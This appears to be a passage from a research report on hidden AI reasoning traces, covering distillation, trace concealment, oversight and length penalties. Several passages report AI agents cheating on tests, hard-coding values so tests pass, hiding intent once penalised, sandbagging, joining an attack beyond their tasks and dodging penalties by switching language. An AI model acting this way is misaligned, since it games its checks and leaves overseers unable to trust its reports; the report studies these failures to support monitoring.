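| OpenAI's commercial models | Hidden | Summary on request, encrypted copy |
| Anthropic's Claude | Hidden | Summary (only on request for newer models), encrypted copy |
| Google's Gemini | Hidden | Summary, encrypted copy |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Readable | |
| Open models from DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiMo | Readable | |

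Customers with special contracts may still be able to get the full reasoning. McCanna, writing on a personal blog in mid-2026, interpreted Anthropic's guide as offering this to customers with an enterprise agreement. The guide's November 2026 version says that no display setting returns the full reasoning.

### What an API returns now

Claude's reply arrives in labelled blocks. The first, the thinking block, has one field for a summary of the reasoning and another for an encrypted copy of the reasoning itself. The answer follows in a separate block. When the customer's software sends the thinking block back, Anthropic's server decrypts the copy for the model and ignores any text the customer has added to an empty summary field.

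OpenAI's format is similar. *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a post on the company's developer forum, describes a reasoning item that contains a list of summaries and an encrypted field. The item also has a field for readable reasoning, which only the gpt-oss models fill.

With this arrangement, a provider doesn't have to store its customers' conversations, but it must send customers the text it wants to keep secret. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) reported recovering hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies have since fixed the weakness.

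Anthropic now checks that each encrypted block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. The check applies to every account on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. On several models, only the account that created a block or a linked account can reuse it.

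Measures against copying also cause problems for honest customers. Many agent products rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten a long session or to change the available tools partway through. Under the new rules, the API returns an error when they do this. A customer can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead, but the model must then continue without it and may use many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Several Claude models may also refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning as part of an answer.

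### The accusations of 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published accounts of what they called distillation attacks by Chinese companies. Anthropic published the most detailed one in February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with Claude. For comparison, OpenThoughts3, a large public collection of reasoning data, has 1.2 million examples. All three American companies said this kind of use broke their terms of service.

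Anthropic's own numbers count the interactions it judged to be distillation attempts. They don't measure how much of the text ended up in a finished model or how much it helped. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1. If that is true, hiding the traces did not prevent distillation, because OpenAI had never offered o1's raw traces through its API.

Panfilov and colleagues found a more direct sign of copying in Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. When they began its reasoning with a few words from Claude's, the rest of its reasoning and its answer both shifted towards Claude's style. They saw no comparable effect in other models they tried. We would expect this if Kimi K3 had learned from Claude's output, but some of that output is on the public internet, where a developer could have collected it unintentionally.

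On 22 April 2026, the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology. One witness was Helen Toner, interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and a member of OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and that doing so clearly helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that they could follow American developers so closely.

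Toner also argued that distillation gives a company less than stealing a model's weights would. A company that steals the weights has the whole model, but one that collects the model's output has only training data. It still needs chips, engineers and a training process, though it may be able to shorten or skip some stages. Toner pointed to other explanations for Chinese progress as well. Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative", and American companies have lost secrets through hacking and their own staff. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology.

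Toner said that public information doesn't settle how much distillation contributes. The effect could be large, but her testimony weakens the case for treating the trace as the most important secret. She warned that narrow measures against distillation could draw effort away from other threats, and that stricter detection would probably block some legitimate customers.

### Whether concealment works

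Concealment works well against a copier who trains only on what the API returns. Zhang and colleagues tested a less direct approach, in which they trained a helper model to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and, if there was one, a summary. They then trained students on these synthetic traces. The helper learned from a model whose traces anyone can read, either R1 or a much weaker model distilled from it. The table gives the results for their Qwen student when the model being copied was GPT-5.4 mini. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

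| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Synthetic traces, helper trained on the weak model | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Synthetic traces, helper trained on R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |

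The summaries did great damage, and the one for the vector problem suggests why. It describes each step and includes a promise to make everything clear, but it contains none of the mathematics. A student model that learns to write like this instead of working through the problem has probably lost a skill it had.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding the trace does not stop others from copying a model's reasoning ability. Their best results for GPT-5.4 mini are weaker evidence for this than they seem. On JEEBench, the student did exactly as well with R1's public traces as with synthetic traces based on GPT-5.4 mini, so it may have gained little from the model whose reasoning was hidden. R1 is also about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so a copier with access to R1 has little need for GPT-5.4 mini.

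Their experiment on R1 itself is a better test, because the helper had learned only from the weak model and R1 was far stronger. R1's real traces raised the Qwen student's JEEBench score by 15.4 points, and the synthetic traces by 8.0. By that measure, a copier could get about half the benefit of the real traces without seeing them. Ten thousand queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost only about $173, not including the cost of training the helper and the student.

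The results for code were much weaker. Most students gained little or got worse on a coding test, and the Llama student got worse even with R1's real traces. A copier therefore can't assume that training on more reasoning will help with every kind of task.

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) later made the helper more general in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*. They trained one on traces from four open model families and used it on models it had not seen. When they used it with answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, a student scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K and 6.4 points higher on MATH500 than with training on the answers alone. The students were very small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and each score came from a single run.

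Wang (2026) goes further in *TraceForge*, claiming that synthetic traces written in the style of the student's own model family teach it better than the teacher's real ones. A student trained on Claude Fable 5's answers with such traces scored 68.3% on a coding test, against 64.6% with what Wang describes as Fable 5's own reasoning. This evidence is weak because each result comes from one training run, and the comparison student's score fell to 33.5% partway through before recovering, so a gap of four points could easily be chance. Anthropic's API has only ever returned summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, so the traces Wang treats as real may not have been. The paper also promotes a service that sells access to the synthetic traces. In the same experiment, a student trained using Zhang and colleagues' method scored only 3.7%, so synthetic traces can evidently fail badly when someone else tries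 to make them.

None of these experiments produced a student anywhere near the best commercial models. The students had at most nine billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues sent at most 25,000 queries to the model they were copying. A well-funded rival could train much larger students on far more data and add reinforcement learning. We can't tell from these experiments how much hiding the trace would slow such a company down, but they suggest that it makes copying harder and less reliable without preventing it. Hiding the trace also protects only the reasoning that rivals can't get elsewhere. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues could still collect raw traces from five open model families.

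Synthetic traces are much less useful for checking a model than for copying it. Shen and colleagues asked another model which of two reconstructions was closer to a real trace, one based on the answer from the model that wrote the trace or one based on a different model's answer. It chose the right one between 57% and 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A student model can learn from text that doesn't match the real trace, but an auditor needs to know what the original model actually wrote. In the invoice case, a helper that saw only the final answer would probably write sincere-looking reasoning about two rounding edge cases, without the line "That isn't really a fix."

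### Altering the trace instead of hiding it

A developer could also show customers a trace but make it hard to learn from. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, the teacher model reasons normally and a later step rewrites the trace. The small Qwen student scored 74.9% on GSM8K after training on clean traces but only 13.6% after training on rewritten ones. Rewriting the trace protected the teacher nearly as well as removing it altogether, which left the student at 6.1%.

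Depending on how it is rewritten, a trace that is hard to distil from may also mislead a person trying to follow it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims for a rewrite that keeps the original information while still hindering distillation. If that works well, customers could get a much fuller account than a summary gives, though they would still have to trust the developer that the rewrite left out nothing important.

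When the trace is rewritten afterwards, the developer's own monitor can still read the clean original. Rewriting also protected the trace much better than telling the teacher to produce a hard-to-copy one from the start, which the rewriting researchers also tried.

Antidistillation sampling instead changes the probabilities from which the model draws each token of its trace, favouring text that still leads to a correct answer but is less useful for training a student model. No unaltered version of the trace exists, so the developer's monitor has to read the altered text, and so does the model, which uses its trace as working memory. If the changes made the reasoning harder for a monitor to follow, full access to the trace would not help an auditor.

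A copier can also get around all of these defences easily. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who can build synthetic traces from answers can throw the altered trace away. Customers who wanted to check the model's work would be left with the damaged text. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, would do less harm to readers. They can't prevent copying, but they might help a developer prove it if the pattern survives the copier's rewriting and training.

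## What concealment does to oversight

A developer that hides reasoning traces from customers can still read all of them, so hiding them need not weaken its own monitoring. Some people in the industry argue that hiding traces improves it.

### The safety argument for keeping traces private

The Frontier Model Forum asks developers not to train traces to "look nice". It also declines to recommend that they publish traces, because it is concerned that doing so would put them under pressure to clean them up.

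Suppose the engineer in the invoice case could read the line "That isn't really a fix" and complained about it. The developer could try to stop the model from taking such shortcuts, but it would be easier to penalise traces that admit to them. In experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a model penalised in this way kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Milder complaints could have a similar effect. A trace might be rude about a customer, or work through a dangerous request before refusing it. Training such passages away teaches the model to leave things out. Letting only the safety team read the trace avoids these customer complaints.

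A summary can relieve most of this pressure, though, because a separate model writes it and the developer can make it polite and safe without changing the model that does the reasoning. The developer could show the engineer a summary and still let the software company open the raw trace when something goes wrong. OpenAI already recommends roughly this for gpt-oss. Some pressure would return if thousands of customers had access, because embarrassing passages would end up on social media, but an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement would create almost none. The safety argument therefore supports giving end users a summary. It is a much weaker reason to refuse raw traces to business customers, where the main remaining reason is to prevent distillation, and it is no reason to refuse them to auditors.

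Developers may also want to train on traces for reasons unrelated to customers. The Forum accepts that process supervision, which rewards individual steps of reasoning, might be the safer choice even if it makes traces harder to monitor.

### Training has reached hidden traces anyway

Keeping a reasoning trace private protects it only if the developer also avoids shaping it through training. OpenAI says it aims "to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". That wording allows weak or indirect pressure, and OpenAI's models have probably had some of both.

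Much reinforcement learning depends on graders, language models that read a record of each attempt and score it. If the record includes the trace, the model being trained can raise its score by changing what it writes there, even though nobody meant to reward this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let graders see the trace, and both now consider it a mistake.

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had given its reward system access to the reasoning trace in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

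METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on Opus 4's traces was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. The cause seems to have been that Anthropic had not decided how much it cared about keeping traces out of training. Reading more of the model's traces would probably not have revealed the problem, since a trace doesn't show how the developer trained the model that wrote it.

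Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have caught the 8% error with little effort by inspecting exactly what the reward system received in 100 random episodes. The chance that all 100 would have looked clean is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To find that one, a developer needs an automatic test, such as changing only the trace and checking whether the score changes.

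In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces out of training. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some of its graders had received traces too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much harm. Graders that received the trace gave much the same scores as graders that didn't, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

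Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but describes a kind of damage that these tests could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts for it. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Average scores would hardly change, yet over a long enough training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the subject. Whether 15 in a million is enough depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company keeps secret for commercial reasons. Without that number, the most important one, the reviewer personally estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused, and that there was around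 a 3% chance the models had learned to suppress such statements.

Customers could not read the raw traces of GPT-5.4 or Mythos Preview, but errors still led to training on them. An outsider therefore can't assume that a developer hasn't trained on a trace just because it is hidden. The argument for privacy may still hold, because if customers had been able to read the traces, their complaints might have led to far more training on them than the errors did.

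Training on the answers can also put pressure on the trace, as Korbak and colleagues warned, and new models may pick up bad habits by learning from older models' output. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these two effects matter more than the accidental grading. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, guesses that Claude models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the answer. Hiding the trace doesn't protect it from the effects of training on the answers, because customers still read and judge those answers.

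There is some evidence that not training against the reasoning trace helps keep misbehaviour visible. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it learned of cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, much of it fairly overt. METR took this as a good sign about OpenAI's safety practices, including its policy against such training, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. On that reasoning, a clean trace is weak evidence of good behaviour unless outsiders know how the developer trained the model.

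### Who has to work without the trace

In May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. Developers told VentureBeat and wrote on Google's forum that they had used the raw reasoning to find where a model went wrong, correct their instructions and tune agents that carry out long series of steps. One wrote that without it, they had to "guess" why the model failed.

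In the invoice case, for example, if the software company learns that its agent typed in two fixed amounts, it needs to know why. The model may have failed to find the rounding function, or it may have found it and taken the engineer's request too literally. The summary fits either explanation. The raw trace includes the words "the request was to get the tests passing", which suggests that the company could reduce the problem by changing its instructions to the agent.

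Sometimes customers can't even tell that a model is reasoning. *Gemini Hidden Reasoning* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash took much longer to begin its answers than other models, and concludes from timing it at different settings that it was reasoning by default and hiding the text.

Customers also pay for this text. If a model writes a 6,000-token trace and a 500-token answer, about 92% of the output charge is for text the customer can't read. The customer has to trust the provider's token count and can't see whether the model used those tokens to work on the problem or to repeat the same check twenty times.

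People who want to check an answer may lose less. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces, and that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He also doubts that traces explain how models reach their answers, since models trained on false traces with correct results can learn to solve problems just as well. His first point is persuasive for someone reading on a phone. It matters less to a business that can have another model search the 30 pages. Monitors also catch more misbehaviour when they can read the trace. A doctor or lawyer who relies on the model has a strong reason to check its working but little time to do it.

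Academic researchers can study the traces of open models, but they need a developer's permission to read those of the leading commercial models. So they can't easily test whether findings about R1 or gpt-oss hold for the models most people use.

Customers have pushed back against concealment, with limited success. After R1's visible reasoning proved popular, ChatGPT began showing fuller summaries. When Google hid Gemini's reasoning, one subscriber said in *Massive Regression*, a thread on the company's forum, that they had cancelled, and urged others to do the same. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. But he accepted that developers had good uses for it and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. He thought raw reasoning might become a "critical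 requirement" as AI systems grew more complex.

Demand for visible reasoning has gotten customers better summaries, but the leading American companies have not restored the raw text for their commercial models. Customers who need the raw text can switch to an open model, which VentureBeat presented as an opportunity for R1 and its rivals. The companies fear being copied, and the risk of losing these customers has evidently not been enough to make them restore it.

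### Whether a summary can stand in for the trace

There is very little evidence on how accurately commercial summaries reflect raw traces. To check a summary, researchers must compare it with the raw trace, which developers normally don't release. In 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* noted that no tools existed for this comparison.

Google's staff conceded in *Massive Regression* that its summaries of the model's reasoning lacked the "depth and nuance" developers needed, especially for debugging prompts. METR also treats summaries as an inadequate substitute for raw traces. Its checklist for Anthropic asked the company to confirm that METR could get raw, unaltered traces that were "not summarized."

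Developers could measure the loss themselves by running the same monitor on the raw traces and on summaries of the same sessions, then comparing its scores on tests like those of Guan and colleagues. They could publish the difference without revealing any traces. An average would still hide some failures, because a summariser can be accurate nearly all the time and leave out the one sentence that matters, as in the invoice case.

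A summary also has two conflicting jobs, which are to protect the trace and to let outsiders see bad behaviour. It protects the trace because the developer can make the summary polite and inoffensive instead of the trace. But the more the developer does this, the less an outsider can rely on the summary to reveal bad behaviour. Kambhampati compares a summary to the clean explanation a teacher gives the class after solving a problem with many false starts. That explanation helps a student, but an auditor may need to see the false starts.

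### What outside evaluators have been able to read

METR publishes unusually detailed accounts of its access. The table shows what METR worked from in five exercises and how much control the companies had over what it published.

| Exercise | What METR worked from | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, August to October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions | Anthropic reviewed the text and made no changes |
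| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Test results, 81 transcripts with visible reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Internal models of four companies, February to March 2026 | Raw traces, information about internal use and monitoring | Companies could redact their own information but not veto the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Test results, raw traces through the API | OpenAI had to approve the report |
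| Hugging Face attack, July to August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts with raw traces | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

Reasoning traces are most useful for telling whether a model did badly on a test on purpose. A model that hides an ability gets the same score as one that lacks it, but it may write down its decision to fail. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had another AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

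The evidence on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was thinner. METR had a monitor and its own staff examine the 81 transcripts. The monitor flagged seven for signs of sandbagging, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. The same kind of monitor had caught 79% of sandbagging in examples METR constructed earlier. Even if a perfect reader found no sandbagging in 81 randomly chosen transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. METR called its evidence weak and also relied on the model's limited abilities and results from similar systems.

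The terms of access may have kept the sample small. OpenAI provided the visible reasoning without zero data retention, so it did not promise to delete what METR sent. An evaluator that wants to keep its tests out of future training data would hesitate to send many of them under those terms. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and did not verify this independently.

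METR needed the traces less for finding ordinary cheating, because cheating in a coding task often leaves evidence in the code. Its monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and staff confirmed 14, although METR could see the reasoning for only a small share of the runs. The traces were more useful for learning what a model understood about its situation. For example, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, which bears on whether its behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

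The Hugging Face investigators could have reconstructed much of the attack from the agents' messages to one another. They learned from the raw traces why individual agents joined in, and that agents did so despite recognising that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. The Decoder reports that METR now wants investigations of such incidents to establish how an agent's reasoning developed during the incident. Investigators would struggle to do that with only summaries.

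Readers of the public report saw much less than the investigators did. Greenblatt and the two METR investigators gave OpenAI a private version with over 100 raw excerpts from traces. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. Preventing distillation seems a weak reason for this limit, because s1's developers needed 1,000 complete traces to train it, and a hundred short excerpts would give a rival very little to train on. The excerpts might reveal other secrets, such as details of OpenAI's training, but the public can't judge that without seeing them.

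The terms can also affect what evaluators write. In the exercise with four companies, any company that had not yet approved the use of its information could leave without the public knowing. METR says its need for good relationships with developers influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither firmly established nor important to the risk assessment. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free use of the models, and it used roughly $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation.

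Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has also worked with raw OpenAI traces. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a highly critical blog post, says that excerpts from o3's traces first became public in an Apollo paper. Redwood Research then cited those excerpts as evidence that OpenAI's models openly describe their intent to misbehave, a judgement it could not have made from summaries. Apollo's and UK AISI's terms of access are less well documented than METR's.

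This negotiation is unnecessary when a developer publishes the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 evaluation of R1 as having no company involvement. Anyone who doubts an evaluator's reading of R1's traces can generate new traces.

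## Shorter reasoning to save money

A developer pays to generate every reasoning trace, even if it hides the trace from everyone outside the company. Training the model to write shorter traces saves money on every query.

### What a long trace costs

Suppose a service answers 10 million queries a day, and its model writes 10,000 reasoning tokens for each one. At $20 per million tokens, the reasoning costs $0.20 a query, or $2 million a day. If the model could do the same work with 60% fewer tokens, the service would save $1.2 million a day.

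The $20 is a provider's list price. The provider's own cost per token is probably lower, and the big companies don't publish it, so outsiders can't use the price to calculate how much a provider saves. The incentive to shorten reasoning also depends on how the provider charges. A provider that sells a flat monthly subscription keeps whatever it saves on tokens. One that bills by token earns less per query when traces are shorter, but customers compare the cost of a finished task, so a rival whose model reasons more briefly can undercut it.

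Long traces also make people wait. At 100 tokens a second, a 10,000-token trace takes 100 seconds and a 4,000-token trace takes 40. An agent may pause like this before every tool call.

Memory is a less visible cost. The chips store a set of numbers for every token so far (the key-value cache), which the model uses to compute the next token. If each token takes up 100 kilobytes, a 10,000-token trace fills a gigabyte by the time it ends, and other customers can't use that memory until it is released. A trace that is 60% shorter needs 60% less memory at its peak and releases it 60% sooner. Leaving aside the memory for the question itself, its memory use multiplied by time is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the original, a saving of 84%.

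Large cuts in token use are realistic. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that cut a coding agent's token use by 67% and let it finish in about half as many rounds. The researchers work at Peking University and Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models.

### How developers shorten traces

Effort settings are the easiest method to reverse, because the model can still write at length when asked. Customers can also prompt the model for terse notes, such as no more than five words a step, but reasoning models often ignore instructions about their traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open models, nine kinds of instruction about how to write its trace, and it followed them about 3% of the time.

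A developer can fine-tune a model to reason more briefly by having it solve each problem many times, then training it on the shortest correct solutions. The model learns to write briefly without being told to, but it also learns to omit whatever those solutions omitted.

Reinforcement learning with a length penalty applies the pressure more directly. In its basic form, the reward for an attempt is

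reward = c − w × L

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the attempt, and w is a weight the developer chooses. With a weight of 0.05 per thousand tokens, a correct answer earns 0.5 after 10,000 tokens and 0.8 after 4,000. Writing another thousand tokens pays off only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. If the developer doubles the weight, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens earns nothing, which is also what the model would get for giving up at once. It could then learn to abandon hard problems.

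Published methods try to avoid this in different ways. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three of them:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed limit and then checks whether the answer is correct. An attempt that fits within the limit gains nothing by being shorter.
- L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and lowers the reward for every token above or below it. Customers can then set the target themselves.
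- The group-relative penalty, which Moonshot AI developed for its Kimi models, compares attempts at the same problem. Correct attempts gain or lose reward according to where they fall between the shortest and the longest, and wrong ones never gain from being short.

The table applies each method to four invented attempts at one problem. The basic penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens. ThinkPrune has a limit of 4,000 tokens. L1 has a target of 4,000 tokens and subtracts 0.1 for each thousand tokens above or below it. Kimi's penalty can add or subtract up to 0.1.

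| Attempt | Basic penalty | ThinkPrune | L1 | Kimi's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.15 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

Kimi's penalty favors shorter solutions no matter how short they already are. Once the model has learned to solve a problem in 2,000 tokens, a 1,000-token solution gets a higher reward. ThinkPrune applies no further pressure once the attempts fit within its token limit. The Xiaomi penalty applies only when every attempt at a problem is correct, and then only to attempts longer than the median, so the model can still write at length on harder problems, where some attempts fail.

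A developer may pressure a model to shorten its reasoning without using any of these methods. Guan and colleagues point out that a reasoning trace has to fit within the maximum amount of text a model can handle, which also rewards the model for compressing its reasoning.

### What a monitor gains or loses

Reasoning models often repeat themselves. If the model in the invoice case had added up the same order five times, a length penalty might remove four of the additions. A monitor would lose no useful information and would have less text to search for the sentence that mattered.

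But a length penalty applies equally to repetition and admissions. The sentence "That isn't really a fix" takes about six tokens, which lowers the model's reward by 0.0003 at the weight above, and it does nothing to help the tests pass. Chance differences in reward between attempts would usually be larger than that, but over a long training run the penalty always pushes in the same direction. The model needs the two fixed amounts to make its edit, so those would probably stay. We therefore expect length pressure to preserve the model's plans better than its doubts about whether to carry them out. Guan and colleagues similarly predict that a length penalty will suppress whatever the model can leave out and still reach its answer.

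The model could also keep the information and write it in fewer tokens. Guan and colleagues suggest that training could move traces away from ordinary English, which is wordy, and towards a more efficient language. A monitor might guess that "HC both" means "hard-code both amounts", but it would struggle with abbreviations that only the model had learned. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) does something similar on purpose to save money. Its model reasons in a reserved set of code tokens instead of words, and a monitor couldn't read them until someone worked out what they meant.

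### What happened when researchers applied length pressure

In an early test, described in *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised models for the number of words in their traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that this had no consistent effect on monitorability, but that the models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by spaces would count a whole sentence as one. Developers who use such a penalty want less computation, but the model is rewarded only for a lower word count. The switch to Chinese would hardly affect a monitor that reads the language, but a human reviewer who doesn't would be unable to read the trace.

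Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* that length penalties would make models harder to monitor. They confirmed this on simple artificial tasks, using a penalty that applied only to reasoning above a fixed length.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then tested a wider range of methods. They used 2,223 competition mathematics problems to train three small open models with between four and eight billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and one called Olmo. They trained each model separately with ThinkPrune, Kimi's penalty, and L1 at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of 15 combinations of model and method.

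A monitor then read only the traces and tried to tell whether a cue in the prompt had changed the model's answer. In one test, the cue revealed what the user wanted to hear. For instance, the model might judge a tax policy after seeing messages that revealed the user's politics. On Guan and colleagues' 0-to-1 score, no trained model fell more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces first summarised the user, then connected the answer to the user's views.

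The other test used 150 medical questions, each with an added sentence supporting a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models. With L1's 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and the smaller Qwen model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

These failures took two forms. In the larger Qwen model, the trace often no longer mentioned the cue. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the suggested wrong answer, up from 6% before the training. In the smaller model, the trace more often mentioned the cue but treated it as support for a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A monitor that searched for the word "colleagues" would find it but could still miss the cue's influence on the answer.

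How far the trace had shrunk from its original length predicted the loss, while the number of tokens left was a poor guide. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than the larger Qwen model after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 against Qwen's 0.83. To judge the risk, an outside auditor would therefore need to know how long a model's traces were before the developer began to shorten them, as well as how long they are now.

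Training for brevity also made some models easier to mislead. Adding a sentence about what doctors most frequently diagnose made Olmo give the suggested wrong answer 25 percentage points more often before training and 39 points more often after training with Kimi's penalty. The monitorability score doesn't penalize this, because it measures only how well the monitor detects the sentence's influence.

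Faithfulness suffered more than monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a trace helped other models predict the answers that the model that wrote it would give to similar questions. After training, traces helped significantly less in 11 of the 15 combinations, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. The original Olmo, for example, predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it also predicted diabetes in about half of its attempts for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still named glucose as the main factor, but a reader could no longer use that to predict the answer. One of the exceptions was the larger Qwen model. Kimi's penalty shortened its traces by 65%, but they became slightly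 more helpful for predicting its answers.

Anwar and colleagues trained a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version of the Xiaomi penalty. Its median trace in one set of tests fell from 681 tokens to 230. Another model then graded the traces from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning behind the answer and whether a person could follow it.

| Test | Grade before | Grade after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
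|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 78.6% | 75.5% |

The grades fell only a little when the traces became two-thirds shorter. Anwar and colleagues also call the effect on accuracy slight, but accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 19 points, which few customers would accept in return for cheaper answers. The lower accuracy also makes the grades harder to interpret, because some of their decline may come from worse reasoning rather than omitted steps.

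They then tried to repair the damage with further training that rewarded the model for traces that made its own answer more predictable. The reward compared the answer's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces the model had written for that question. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the lost grade and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the lost grade. If the GPQA-Diamond result holds up, much of what the judge found missing could be restored with few tokens. The result needs repeating, though, because in a separate comparison in the same paper, the repaired model gets a lower grade than the compressed model does in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

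The model with shortened reasoning also followed instructions about its trace more often, in 9% of attempts instead of 3%. Part of the increase is due to short traces having fewer chances to break a rule, but the rate was still 6% after Anwar and colleagues corrected for length. OpenAI's work on CoT controllability, which is how reliably a model can alter its trace when told to, similarly found that models have less control over their traces when they reason for longer. Shortening the reasoning may therefore give a monitor less to read and also make it easier for the model to disguise what remains.

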